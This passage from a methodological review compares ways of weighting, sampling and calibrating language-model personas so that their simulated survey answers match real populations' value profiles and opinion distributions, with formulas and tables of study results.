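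H-NP therefore fills half of the population with near-copies of one profile, although the people those copies represent presumably differ a great deal from one another. In the formula, $S_0$ is probably too small. The unprompted model is closer to the average person. In the same study, the average profile of the 47 people correlated at 0.91 with that of the models. An average respondent may be useful in the middle of a pool, but Yehudai and colleagues give a different reason for including it.

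### Are people with a dominant value like a value prompt?

The other 47 per cent of the pool depends on a similar assumption, that a person with a dominant value answers like a model told to "greatly value" it. This has some support, since value prompts also raise the neighbouring values and lower the opposite ones, as the ideal rankings of Witte and colleagues require.

But the people counted in each share are less extreme than the prompts. A correlation of 0.50 means that the ideal ranking accounts for only a quarter of the variation among a person's ten scores, so many people in the universalism group fit the universalist ranking only loosely. Erik, for example, would count towards the weight of a prompt about "seeking daring adventures".

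Models also follow a stated value closely. Huang, Qin and colleagues took 3,000 dilemmas from Reddit and offered four possible actions at a time, each reflecting a different value. When they told four models to answer as a person who strongly endorses one of these values, the models chose its action roughly 85 per cent of the time or more. People gave the same answer to a repeated dilemma only 69 per cent of the time, and the values they said they held correlated at 0.41 with the values behind their choices. The study did not separately analyse people with a dominant value, who may be more consistent than the rest.

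If the prompts are too strong, no set of shares can correct for that, and the prompts would need to be milder or state a whole value profile.

### Do the same shares suit every country?

Yehudai and colleagues use a single set of shares. Witte and colleagues found that the shares differ greatly between countries, as three examples from 2014 show (in per cent).

| Assigned value | Sweden | Hungary | Lithuania |
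|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | 31.4 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| Benevolence | 20.9 | 10.4 | 6.9 |
| Self-direction | 18.2 | 4.1 | 1.5 |
| Stimulation | 4.8 | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| Hedonism | 1.0 | 4.8 | 8.4 |
| Achievement | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| Power | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Security | 0.4 | 4.5 | 8.5 |
| Conformity | 2.7 | 5.4 | 11.2 |
| Tradition | 1.6 | 6.7 | 12.4 |
| Non-classified | 18.7 | 53.0 | 41.3 |

About 61 per cent of the simulated respondents would need a different prompt to turn a Swedish H-NP population into a Lithuanian one. The shares can also change quickly within a country. In Portugal, the universalism group grew from 7.8 to 17.0 per cent between 2012 and 2014, while the non-classified group shrank from 46.4 to 36.6 per cent. Values are supposed to be fairly stable, so some of this change may come from the sampling or the classification rule.

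Power and achievement are rare as dominant values everywhere. In a simulated Swedish population of 500, on average only one respondent would have a prompt for either of them. Studying ambitious people would require a much larger population, or oversampling these prompts and correcting for it afterwards.

The value map changes little with the weights, so a simulated Lithuanian population built with Swedish value shares could still produce a good circle, but its answers about equality or religious custom would be very inaccurate. To detect the error, researchers would have to compare the answers to individual questions with a Lithuanian survey.

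## Fitting the weights to survey answers, or weighting all prompts equally

To weight prompts by dominant values, researchers need to know how many people resemble each prompt. Two other approaches don't require this information. One uses regression to find the weights that best reproduce known survey answers, and the other gives every prompt the same weight.

The main studies of these approaches seem to disagree. *Prompts to Proxies* (Wang et al., posted September 2025, revised October 2026) found that a plain average had nearly four times the error of a fitted one. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen et al., 2026) got its best results with equal weights. Neither study tested prompts based only on values. The first mixes values with demographics, politics and personality, while the second combines demographic groups with opinions about the question being asked.

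### Building a pool of personas that disagree

A varied pool of personas can match a population even if none of them resembles a real person, so most of Wang and colleagues' method is a search for personas that disagree with one another.

The search starts from a bank of attributes sorted by subject, such as values and beliefs, political ideology, economic circumstances, cognitive biases and personality. A language model reads the survey and suggests further attributes that might divide respondents. It then writes personas of one or two sentences, each based on about ten attributes. It starts with ten personas per subject, and even those on subjects such as personality include demographic details.

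Next, the model answers the survey as each persona, picking one option per question. For each question, the software calculates the entropy of the answers and divides it by the highest possible value. The result is 0 if all personas agree and 1 if they split evenly over the options. If $H_i(s)$ is this number for question $i$ among the personas on subject $s$, and $H_i$ is the number for the whole pool, the subject's score is

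$$V_s = \sum_i \frac{H_i(s)}{H_i}$$

Suppose the politics personas have an entropy of 0.6 on a question where the whole pool has 0.2. This question adds 3 to the score for politics, and a higher score means more politics personas in the next round. The software also finds the three questions with the least varied answers and uses three quarters of the new personas to test attributes that might divide people on those questions. After five rounds the pool has about 300 personas. So far, the method has used the wording of the questions but no human answers.

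### How the regression sets the weights

Wang and colleagues fit the weights on 70 per cent of a survey's questions, tune the fit on another 15 per cent, and keep the last 15 per cent for testing. Let $d_{j,ik}$ be 1 if persona $j$ picks option $k$ of question $i$, and 0 otherwise. With a weight $w_j$ on each persona, the predicted share of answers on that option is

$$\hat r_{ik} = \sum_j w_j d_{j,ik}$$

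If $r_{ik}$ is the human share, the regression minimises

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i,k}\left(r_{ik}-\hat r_{ik}\right)^2 + \alpha\sum_j |w_j| + \lambda\sum_i\left(m_i-1\right)^2$$

where $n$ is the number of options across all the training questions and $m_i$ is the sum of the predicted shares for question $i$. The first term is the prediction error. The last, with $\lambda = 100$, keeps the predicted shares for each question close to a total of 100 per cent. The middle term is an L1 penalty, which tends to set many weights to exactly zero. In the main tests, about 106 personas per pool kept some weight.

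The weights can be negative, unlike the weights of a mixture. If they were all positive and summed to 1, the middle term would always equal $\alpha$ and would not affect the choice of weights. If the negative weights sum to −0.2, the positive ones must sum to 1.2, and the absolute values add up to 1.4. Wang and colleagues note that the penalty mainly discourages negative weights.

A negative weight subtracts a persona's answers from the total. In the earlier example about religious customs, no mixture of the tradition prompt, the self-direction prompt and the unprompted model could put more than 80 per cent of the answers on option 3. Weights of −0.1, −0.1 and 1.2 put 94 per cent there, but also −6 per cent on each of options 1 and 5. Wang and colleagues set negative shares to zero and rescale the rest before calculating distances between distributions. In this example, that leaves 84 per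 cent on option 3.

A pool with negative weights can predict answer shares, but it is not a simulated population, because a population can't include a negative number of people. The weights are also poor evidence of who holds which views. In simulations where Wang and colleagues knew which personas had produced the answers, fitting the regression to fewer questions made it select the wrong personas more often but made its predictions only slightly worse.

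### What fitting achieved

The main test used 14 waves of a US survey, the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, on topics from guns to privacy. Wang and colleagues compared their pool with two others of the same size and fitted the weights of all three the same way.

| Pool of 300 personas | Variety of answers (0 to 1) | Mean squared error | Earth mover's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the survey topic alone | 0.45 | 0.025 | 0.085 |
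| Drawn from profiles based on US census data | 0.43 | 0.029 | 0.091 |
| Built by the search for disagreement | 0.53 | 0.014 | 0.066 |

An error of 0.014 means the prediction for each option is typically off by about 12 percentage points, compared with 16 and 17 for the other pools. The new pool had the lowest squared error on every wave. All three pools had fitted weights, so this result supports searching for varied personas but does not show whether fitting helps.

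The test of fitting the weights used a single survey wave, on trust in science. The typical miss in the last column is the square root of the error.

| Method | Mean squared error | Typical miss, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 300 answers as "an average adult" in the US | 0.0918 | 30 |
| The varied pool with equal weights | 0.0332 | 18 |
| Personas written from the topic alone, with fitted weights | 0.0285 | 17 |
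| The varied pool with fitted weights | 0.0087 | 9 |

Varying the prompts accounted for about 70 per cent of the full method's reduction in error, and fitting the weights accounted for the rest. The fitted weights had an advantage because the regression, unlike the plain average, used human answers to other questions in the same survey.

Varied answers did not guarantee a good fit either. On the same wave, the pools for Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash had nearly equal entropy, but DeepSeek's error was 0.0165, almost twice Gemini's. Personas can disagree in ways that people do not, and this raises the entropy score just as much as human-like disagreement does.

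Wang and colleagues also reused one pool for several groups of people by refitting only the weights. For 22 subgroups of Americans, the standard version did worse than a model that other researchers had trained on subgroup answers from other waves of the American Trends Panel. It roughly matched that model on mean squared error after the team added an artificial respondent that spreads every answer evenly over the options, which received an average weight of between 0.37 and 0.41. So even a pool chosen for its variety missed a lot of the spread in human answers, and the regression made up for much of this with answers that were close to random.

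### Personas written for Americans, with weights for Hong Kong

The method had an error of 0.015 for the United States, 0.014 for Great Britain and 0.024 for Hong Kong on data from the World Values Survey. Wang and colleagues then fitted new weights for the United States personas to answers from Hong Kong. On average, this predicted Hong Kong's answers better than personas written for Hong Kong did.

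They attribute this to the greater variety of the American pool. But the difference was small. The American pool had an entropy of 0.572 and the Hong Kong pool had 0.548, which varied by about 0.02 between runs. Answers in the two places are also fairly similar, and the shares on each option have a correlation of 0.85.

The personas written for Hong Kong did better more often on questions where the two populations differ most. Both sets of personas made larger errors on these questions, and the model's answers leaned towards American ones. A researcher who wants a good average score could reuse the American personas, but local personas still help on the questions that matter most for studying how values differ between cultures.

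### Groups from public statistics

Wu and colleagues set out to predict opinions where no survey answers are available. For each question and country, they divide the population into groups by age and gender, and add education, religion or ethnicity if a language model considers them relevant. Public statistics give the share of people with each attribute. Joint shares, such as the proportion of older Christian women with a degree, are often not available, so the researchers multiply the separate ones:

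$$\bar w_i = \prod_k P(A_k = a_{ik})$$

where $a_{ik}$ is the value of attribute $A_k$ in group $i$. This assumes that the attributes are independent, which is often false, since older people are less likely to have a degree in many countries. They then remove impossible groups, have the model remove implausible ones, and rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1. On average, about 32 groups per question and country are left.

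For each group, a model writes one persona and then one to three views that such a person might hold on the question. In one Belgian example the persona is Pieter, a Christian software engineer. One version of Pieter thinks Germany has too much influence in the European Union, and the other thinks the amount is about right. The model answers the survey question under each view, and Wu and colleagues read the probabilities of the options directly. If $P_{ij}(k)$ is the probability of option $k$ under view $j$ of group $i$, and the group has $J_i$ views, the prediction is

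$$P(k) = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{1}{J_i}\sum_{j=1}^{J_i} P_{ij}(k)$$

The views within a group always count equally, but the group weights $w_i$ can be population shares, equal weights or "inverse" weights proportional to $1-w_i$. The weights for the 29 groups in the Belgian example are as follows.

| Weighting | Largest group | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|
| Population shares | 11.7% | 0.02% |
| Equal | 3.4% | 3.4% |
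| Inverse | 3.2% | 3.6% |

Equal weighting gives a group containing about one in 6,400 Belgians as much influence as the largest group, Christian men of working age with higher education. The inverse weights hardly differ from equal ones, because $1-w_i$ is close to 1 for nearly every group. Both therefore gave almost the same results throughout the study, which in effect tested only two distinct weightings.

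Because the model writes new views for every question, this design produces no simulated respondents and cannot reproduce the value structure.

### Several views per group mattered more than the weights

Wu and colleagues tested the method on 28,763 combinations of question and country from the World Values Survey and Pew's international surveys, and separately on 1,676 of these about health and the environment. Their main baseline was Modular Pluralism, which adds comments from small models trained on different communities' texts. The table gives Jensen-Shannon distances for the full set, calculated with natural logarithms, so the maximum is 0.83 instead of 1.

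| Model | Modular Pluralism | Population shares | Equal weights | Equal weights, one view per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.329 | 0.288 | 0.287 | 0.306 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.337 | 0.275 | 0.267 | 0.340 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.355 | 0.275 | 0.268 | 0.385 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.337 | 0.284 | 0.276 | 0.396 |

Across both sets of questions, the best weighting reduced the distance by 8.4 to 26.4 per cent compared with Modular Pluralism. Switching from population shares to equal weights made a difference of at most 3 per cent. But with only one view per group, the distance rose by 7 to 44 per cent on the full set, and three of the four models did worse than Modular Pluralism.

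Removing the demographic groups but keeping several views raised the distance much less, to between 0.30 and 0.31, so a range of opinions contributed more than demographic detail on this broad set of questions. On the health and environment questions, Mistral did better with one view per group, while the other three models again did worse.

These results don't transfer easily to value prompts. A view such as "Germany has too much influence" nearly determines the answer, whereas a value prompt requires the model to infer what a person with that value would think. The spread in this method comes largely from asking a model to list plausible opinions and weighting them all equally, however common each one is.

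Listing more varied opinions did not help. When Wu and colleagues had a larger model, Qwen3-32B, write the personas and views, the views were more varied, but the distance rose from 0.268 to 0.279 on the full set and from 0.255 to 0.310 on health and the environment.

### Why equal weights came out slightly ahead

Wu and colleagues found that larger groups tended to have larger errors, so weighting by population share gives more influence to the worse predictions. The link is weak, with a rank correlation between a group's weight and its error of −0.01 to 0.06 on the full set, depending on how rich the countries were, and at most 0.14 on the health questions. They measured error by comparing each group's predicted answers with those of the whole country, so predictions for a group that thinks differently from the country would count as wrong even if they matched the group's answers perfectly.

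Another possible reason is that averaging cancels errors best when many predictions count about equally, and population shares concentrate the weight on some groups. In the Belgian example, the shares are about as concentrated as equal weights on 16 groups would be, so nearly half of the benefit of having 29 groups is lost. It is also possible that the shares are too imprecise to help, since they are rough estimates made by multiplying the shares of attributes that are not independent.

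The advantage of equal weights also depended on the measure. By earth mover's distance, equal weights still did better than population shares for all four models on the full set, but population shares did slightly better for two of them on the health questions. Weighting by group size gained nothing here, but the population shares were rough and the predictions imperfect, so this is no reason to ignore good population data.

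### Why averaging worked in one study and failed in the other

Wang and colleagues compared equal weights with weights fitted to human answers, while Wu and colleagues compared equal weights with population shares. Both results can be true, since equal weights may be better than rough population shares and still much worse than fitted weights.

The pools also serve different purposes. In the first, the search for disagreement determines how many personas hold a given view. If the software adds 50 personas because they disagree with everyone else about guns, they get a sixth of the weight in a plain average, even if hardly anyone shares their view, and the regression has to correct for this. In the second pool, each persona represents a group that probably exists, with views that a model rated as plausible, so a plain average is a reasonable first guess.

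The form of the answers also matters. Wang and colleagues count one pick per persona, while Wu and colleagues average probabilities. Suppose 100 personas each lean 60 to 40 towards "yes". Averaging their probabilities gives 60 per cent "yes", but counting each persona's more likely answer gives 100 per cent. A regression can partly correct this by giving weight to personas that lean the other way, but a plain average cannot.

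Researchers face the same choice when they ask a model to state percentages. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) averages the percentages its personas state and treats counting single picks as the alternative. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), a benchmark of simulated survey answers, stated percentages came much closer than single answers to human answers on the General Social Survey. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (the square of the Jensen-Shannon distance) was 0.011 to 0.023 for stated percentages and 0.056 to 0.090 for single answers. This supports using distributions, though stated percentages are not the same as the probabilities that Wu and colleagues read from the model.

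Wu and colleagues also ran both methods on the same 3,669 combinations of question and country, from 19 countries. Their own method had the lower Jensen-Shannon distance on all four models, by 4 to 19 per cent, although it used no survey answers. Its lead by earth mover's distance was smaller, at 2 to 10 per cent. The difference between the measures may come from options that no persona with a nonzero weight picks. Jensen-Shannon distance penalises a missing option heavily, while earth mover's distance penalises it lightly if the answers go to a neighbouring option instead.

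The conditions in this comparison did not favour fitting. The regression used only 35 per cent of the questions for training, half the share Wang and colleagues use, and the questions came from many surveys, while their method treats each survey separately. The models were also small, and Wang and colleagues had found larger errors with small models.

The most useful experiment would be to fit weights to the groups and views of Wu and colleagues, because their stored predictions can be reweighted without running the model again. This would show how much fitting adds when the pool already resembles a population.

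### What fitting needs, and what it costs

The standard setup fits the weights using human answers to 85 per cent of a survey's questions, then predicts the answers to the remaining 15 per cent. Fewer questions can be enough. When Wang and colleagues fitted weights to an older round of the World Values Survey, one version had an error of 0.0122 with five questions and 0.0097 with 72.

The questions used to fit the weights also have to be related to the ones researchers want to predict. In a harder test, Wang and colleagues fitted the weights on answers about general attitudes, religion and ethics, then predicted answers about politics.

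| Population | Error on held-out questions from a random split | Error on politics after fitting on other topics |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.015 | 0.022 |
| Great Britain | 0.014 | 0.025 |
| Hong Kong | 0.024 | 0.028 |

The political questions may be harder, but there is also reason to expect fitted weights to transfer badly. Suppose a fifth of a population puts tradition first, half of these people call religious custom extremely important, and nobody else does. The human share for that answer is then 10 per cent. If the model always gives that answer under the tradition prompt, the regression will give the prompt a weight of 0.1, half the true share of traditionalists. This corrects the model's exaggeration on that question. But under the same prompt, the model might answer a question about family just as real traditionalists do, and their views would then count for half as much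 as they should.

Fitted weights therefore reflect both how common a view is and how much the model distorts it, and the distortion can change with the topic. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026), a review of methods for correcting simulated answers, similarly warns that a correction for one outcome is not generally guaranteed to work for others. Wang and colleagues claim only that their weights generalise to new questions within the same survey, population and topic.

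Human answers from another survey round can also predict better than fitted personas. Wang and colleagues hid some American answers from one round of the World Values Survey and tried to recover them. Using the answers from the next round unchanged gave an error of 0.0036, about a third of the fitted personas' error. The personas helped when they predicted only the change between rounds, which reduced the error to 0.0032.

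Both methods are cheap to run. Wang and colleagues' method costs about $0.80 for a Pew survey of roughly 100 questions and $1.70 to $1.80 for the World Values Survey. A typical Pew run takes 26 minutes. On the survey about trust in science, the improvement levelled off at about 170 personas, which cost $0.55.

Wu and colleagues instead report computing time, which was about 17 hours on one graphics processor for their full set, or roughly two seconds per question and country. Modular Pluralism took almost as long, while asking the model directly took 14 minutes. With only the five most heavily weighted views, their method still beat Modular Pluralism in most cases. Results levelled off at 20 to 30 views, while the full method used 88 on average.

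None of these figures include the cost of collecting human answers. The review of correction methods recommends counting the answers used for fitting, tuning and testing when comparing methods. When a public survey already includes related questions, its answers cost nothing extra. For a new population, researchers would have to run a survey before fitting any weights, whereas the method of Wu and colleagues needs only public statistics.

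## Sampling whole value profiles instead of single values

In the methods described so far, researchers write the prompts and then choose weights for them. They can avoid choosing weights by having each prompt describe a randomly chosen survey respondent. Profiles that are common in the population then turn up more often than rare ones, so every prompt can count equally. Each prompt has to describe a whole value profile, because few people's priorities come down to a single value.

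### What a dominant value leaves out

Suppose two people both rank benevolence first, but one ranks security second and the other self-direction. If the model is prompted only with each person's dominant value, both get the same prompt, so their simulated answers to a question about police powers will differ only by chance.

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) grouped about 95,000 World Values Survey respondents into five clusters by their scores on all ten of Schwartz's values. To get these scores, they had five language models vote on which values each survey question reflects, then averaged each person's answers for each value on a scale from 0 to 1. They clustered 20,000 respondents by repeatedly merging the most similar groups until five remained, then assigned everyone else to the cluster of their nearest neighbour.

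| Cluster | Share | Description in the text | Highest values in the results table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious Idealist | 37.1% | High stimulation and self-direction | Power, universalism, conformity |
| Quiet Conformist | 24.4% | Low on all ten values | Self-direction, stimulation, universalism |
| Conventional Authority | 14.4% | High power, almost no stimulation | Power, self-direction, universalism |
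| Driven Achiever | 13.7% | High power and self-direction | Universalism, tradition, conformity |
| Dynamic Challenger | 10.5% | Very high stimulation, power and self-direction | Stimulation, power, self-direction |

No single-value prompt describes the Dynamic Challengers, who combine openness to change with a desire for power, or the Quiet Conformists, for whom no value stands out.

The study by Zhang and colleagues is more useful as evidence that people combine values in varied ways than as a source of five prompts to copy, because its details are shaky. For the Curious Idealists and the Driven Achievers, who make up half the sample, the text does not match the table on which values are high. All five language models linked the importance of friends to stimulation and conformity, although benevolence seems the obvious choice. The scoring formula does not subtract each person's average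 rating, so some Quiet Conformists may just be people who rate everything low. Zhang and colleagues also chose the number of clusters partly by judgement, inspecting the order of the mergers and then checking how well the clusters separate.

### Training a model on a value profile

Kang, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Values to Opinions*, had already worked with whole profiles, but they changed the model instead of the prompt. They grouped 54,763 people from 28 European countries into 100 clusters by their scores on ten values, then added each country's average profile. In a method they call value injection, they trained a separate copy of LLaMA-7B, a small open model, for each of the resulting 128 profiles.

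In one example profile, tradition has the highest score, 4.2 out of 6, and stimulation comes second with 3.4. These values are nearly opposite each other on Schwartz's circle, so a prompt for tradition alone would lower the stimulation score.

The training used arguments labelled with the values they express. In the first task, the model learned which arguments a person with the target profile would make. It learned to write "I would say" before an argument if the profile's score for the expressed value was at least 3, and "I would not say" otherwise. If an argument expressed several values, the lowest of their scores counted. In the second task, the model learned to rate arguments on the six-step scale of the Portrait Values Questionnaire, with the profile's scores as the right answers. A score of 5.2 became a 5 in 80 per cent of cases and a 6 in the rest, so the average remained 5.2.

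The trained models then answered the questionnaire itself and typically missed their target scores by about 0.9 points. With the profile in the prompt and no training, the typical miss was about 1.9 points for ChatGPT and 2.2 for LLaMA. Much of this gain came from training on the format. The mean squared error was 0.053 after training on the rating task alone, 0.182 after training on the argument task alone, and 0.034 after training on both.

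Kang and colleagues also tested the models on European Social Survey questions about trust, well-being, politics and democracy. The error was 0.099 with training, 0.137 for LLaMA with the profile in the prompt, and 0.169 for ChatGPT, which often refused to give an opinion. On everyday situations, training barely reduced the error (0.071 against 0.073).

Each trained model represents the average of a cluster or country, so it does not capture disagreement within the group. Random rounding adds only a little variation. Kang and colleagues scored every model against its own group and did not pool the 100 clusters into a population, although they could have used the cluster sizes as weights. A new profile also needs a new round of training. Putting the profile in the prompt avoids that training and makes it practical to simulate one respondent at a time.

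### Personas from real respondents' answers

Abels and colleagues build each persona from one real respondent's answers to the ten World Values Survey questions used to construct Inglehart and Welzel's two cultural dimensions. The questions cover topics such as the importance of God, national pride, trust in other people, and whether abortion and homosexuality are ever justifiable. A language model writes a sentence starting with "You" for every possible answer in advance. A respondent's persona consists of the sentences that match their ten answers.

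To simulate Moldova, for example, the researchers sample Moldovan respondents and put each respondent's persona into a separate query with the survey question. They read the model's probabilities for the answer options and average them over all personas.

Models easily infer too much from one opinion. Abels and colleagues therefore told the writing model to write sentences that prevent such inferences. For example, a sentence about opposing homosexuality should not suggest conservative views on everything else. Sentences written without this instruction led to larger errors. Whether GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the sentences made no significant difference.

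The test covered 35 other questions from the same survey, on topics from religion and family to confidence in the police. Nine of the ten countries lie at the outer edge of the cultural map, and the tenth is the United Kingdom. Twelve models from five families answered the questions, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and several small open models. The table shows the average gap between predicted and actual national averages, as a share of the scale's length.

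| Country | "Typical person" prompt | Country prompt | Demographic personas | Value personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 0.124 | 0.117 | 0.100 | 0.086 |
| Iceland | 0.125 | 0.157 | 0.114 | 0.097 |
| Sweden | 0.129 | 0.138 | 0.117 | 0.097 |
| Japan | 0.152 | 0.134 | 0.123 | 0.112 |
| Taiwan | 0.154 | 0.154 | 0.138 | 0.099 |
| Colombia | 0.170 | 0.158 | 0.139 | 0.108 |
| Puerto Rico | 0.171 | 0.172 | 0.159 | 0.117 |
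| Moldova | 0.191 | 0.165 | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| Ghana | 0.210 | 0.174 | 0.175 | 0.121 |
| Jordan | 0.213 | 0.170 | 0.167 | 0.125 |
| All ten | 0.164 | 0.154 | 0.138 | 0.108 |

On a ten-point scale, an error of 0.108 is about one point, and 0.138 is about one and a quarter. Value personas had the lowest error in every country when averaged over models, and for every model when averaged over countries. Some individual model-country pairs were exceptions, such as GPT-5.4 answering as Britons, where demographic personas did just as well (0.078 against 0.079).

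Value personas improved predictions most where models usually do badly. Compared with demographic personas, they reduced the error by 31 per cent for Ghana but only 14 per cent for the United Kingdom. Naming the country was less reliable, and for Iceland and Sweden it made predictions worse than asking for a typical person. Adding nationality helped demographic personas a lot but changed little for value personas, which suggests that the ten answers already contain most of the information the country's name would provide.

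Value personas have an advantage over the country prompt because they use real answers from the population, and some test questions are close to the ten source questions. A respondent's views on God and abortion, for example, help predict how important religion is to them and whether they accept divorce. But the information alone does not explain the result, because the same ten answers worked much less well when supplied as examples instead of being turned into descriptions. Abels and colleagues report no comparison with an ordinary regression on the ten answers, so it is hard to tell how much the language model itself contributes.

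All ten answers were useful on average across the countries, but not every answer helped everywhere. The measure of whether people put economic security before self-expression improved predictions for Japan and Sweden but worsened them for Colombia and Puerto Rico.

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) found a similar advantage over demographics for individual people. Language models summarised each person's values in words from examples of their ratings. The summaries kept at least 70 per cent of the useful information in the examples and contained more information than demographic attributes did.

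However, adding detail to a persona does not always make its answers more accurate. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) tested personas with several attributes on more than 70,000 answers from the American part of the World Values Survey. The personas did not clearly improve overall accuracy for either of two open models. Accuracy hardly changed on most questions, but it fell sharply on a few questions and for some underrepresented groups. Gains are probably hard to show in the United States because models already reproduce American opinion well. Abels and colleagues also found that, without personas, errors were smallest in a Western country.

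### Adding spread without moving the average

Value personas gave more varied answers than country prompts, but people's answers still varied much more. Raising the temperature would add variety, but it also pulls the average towards the middle of the scale, which would undo some of the accuracy gained by using personas.

Abels and colleagues correct for the shift with a second factor. If $p_k$ is the probability of option $k$ and $r_k$ is the option's number on the scale, the new probability is

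$$q_k \propto p_k^{1/T}\,e^{\beta r_k}$$

The temperature $T$ flattens the distribution as before. The second factor tilts it towards one end of the scale, and a numerical search finds the $\beta$ that restores the original average. The result has the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the flattened distribution of any distribution with that average.

Suppose a persona mostly chooses option 4 on a five-point scale. At a temperature of 2, the correction works as follows, with probabilities in per cent:

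| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own answer | 1.0 | 4.0 | 15.0 | 60.0 | 20.0 | 3.94 | 0.60 |
| Temperature of 2 | 5.2 | 10.5 | 20.3 | 40.6 | 23.4 | 3.66 | 1.22 |
| With the correction | 2.6 | 6.6 | 16.6 | 42.6 | 31.6 | 3.94 | 0.98 |

Flattening alone lowers the mean because three options are below 4 and only one is above it. A $\beta$ of about 0.25 restores the mean to 3.94 by multiplying each option's probability, relative to the option below it, by 1.29. The variance remains well above its original level.

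Choosing the right temperature requires human data. Abels and colleagues chose the temperature for each test question using people's answers to all the other questions. The corrected distributions were much closer to the human ones. Without the correction, lowering the temperature increased the error in the averages for every kind of prompt, so taking only a model's most likely answer makes even estimates of the average less accurate.

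The correction cannot produce every shape of distribution. At very high temperatures it approaches the flattest distribution with the given mean. For a mean of 3 on a five-point scale, this distribution puts 20 per cent of answers on each option and has a variance of 2. A country where half the people choose 1 and half choose 5 has the same mean but a variance of 4. A simulation can match that variance only if its personas disagree with one another.

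In the paper's notation, $p_k$ belongs to a single persona, and the correction does not change that persona's mean. The variance between personas therefore stays the same, and all the added spread comes from greater variation in each persona's answers.

### Lasting disagreement and random answers

The source of the spread in answers matters even when the spread is right. Suppose a population is half Democrats and half Republicans, and on every issue 80 per cent of each party take their party's side. A simulation can produce this in two ways. It can give each respondent an 80 per cent chance of taking the party's side every time a question is asked. Or it can decide once, for each respondent, which issues they break with the party on, with a 20 per cent chance for each issue.

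| | Random answers | Lasting differences |
|---|---|---|
| Party members who take the party's side | 80% | 80% |
| Correlation between any two issues | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Respondents who switch sides when asked again | 32% | 0% |

If the survey asks each question once, no analysis of its results can distinguish the two populations, because both have the same response distributions and correlations. A researcher could tell them apart by questioning the same respondents again. In the first population, 80 per cent of the Democrats who had opposed a tax rise would support it the next time, although nothing had changed their minds.

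Bang and colleagues found that ordinary personas have too little lasting disagreement. Across three models and three American surveys, the personas' opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and health care for veterans, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's. Party accounted for 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variance in the personas' answers as in real people's. GPT-6.1 Sol, the most advanced model in the study, was the most extreme on both measures, and its simulated party members varied only 41 per cent as much as real ones.

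Political scientists have long known that most people lack the consistent ideologies that all the personas showed in their answers. Philip Converse argued in 1964 that most citizens form their opinions issue by issue, and that consistent ideologies are concentrated among people who follow politics closely.

The usual remedies, such as higher temperatures and backstories, weaken the correlations mainly by making answers more random, which is why they reduce reliability so much. Bang and colleagues checked this by sharpening the same personas' answers until they were about as consistent as people's. The excess correlations returned, and the personas' correlations were further from the human ones than before.

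Using real people's histories does not guarantee a realistic structure either. Jia (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, built personas from the background and earlier survey answers of members of a Dutch panel, then compared them with the same people's later answers. The response distributions improved, especially on topics tied to stable attributes and values. But the personas did not reproduce how people's answers relate to each other, and they were of limited use for predicting individuals.

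### Giving each persona its own lasting views

Bang and colleagues' remedy, Latent-Predisposition Personas, adds three kinds of lasting traits to the demographic and party profile. The software draws these traits at random once for each simulated respondent and repeats them in every prompt. It does not use the real respondent's answers.

The first trait is how closely the person follows politics. The second is a value profile covering tradition, self-direction, security, benevolence, achievement and universalism. Each of these six values is equally likely to be "not very", "somewhat" or "very" important to the person, so there are 729 possible profiles.

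The third trait is a set of departures from the party line. For each subject in the survey, the persona has views that are about the same as those of people with similar politics, or "somewhat" or "noticeably" more liberal or conservative. Following Converse, less engaged people depart more often. The software draws a number from a normal distribution for each subject and compares it with thresholds that depend on engagement, which leads to these shares:

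| Political engagement | Share of respondents | About the same | Somewhat different | Noticeably different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 25% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Medium | 35% | 48% | 47% | 5% |
| Low | 40% | 19% | 34% | 47% |

A respondent who rarely follows politics might therefore be a strong Democrat with rather conservative views on taxes, and will still hold those views when asked again.

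Bang and colleagues then make two adjustments. The first applies a temperature of 0.15 to make each persona more consistent, so a persona that leans 60 to 40 towards one of two answers now gives that answer about 94 per cent of the time. They rely on the differences between personas for variety, whereas Abels and colleagues widen the range of each persona's answers.

The second adjustment matches the personas' combined answers to human totals, either for the whole population or separately for Democrats, Republicans and independents. If the personas together put 30 per cent on the top option but only 20 per cent of people chose it, the adjustment moves a third of each persona's probability on that option to the next one down. The order of the personas on the question stays the same, so most of the links between questions remain. The adjustment brings back some randomness, since a persona that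 always chose the top option now chooses it only two thirds of the time.

### Results at equal reliability

Because random answers can bring correlations down for the wrong reason, the main comparison sets every method to 90 per cent of human reliability. Bang and colleagues add up the squared errors over all pairs of questions and take the square root. Dividing their figures by the square root of the number of pairs gives the typical error in a single correlation:

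| Survey | Model | Two samples of people | New personas | Best other personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate, taxes and other policy issues | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| General Social Survey | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Federal spending | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Climate, taxes and other policy issues | Gemma 4 26B | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| General Social Survey | Gemma 4 26B | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
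| Federal spending | Gemma 4 26B | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

The new personas had the lowest error in all six cases. Their lead was clear on the first two surveys but uncertain on federal spending, especially with Gemma, where another method had the lowest error in about a quarter of the random subsamples. Some other methods are missing from the comparison because they could not reach the required reliability even with extreme sharpening.

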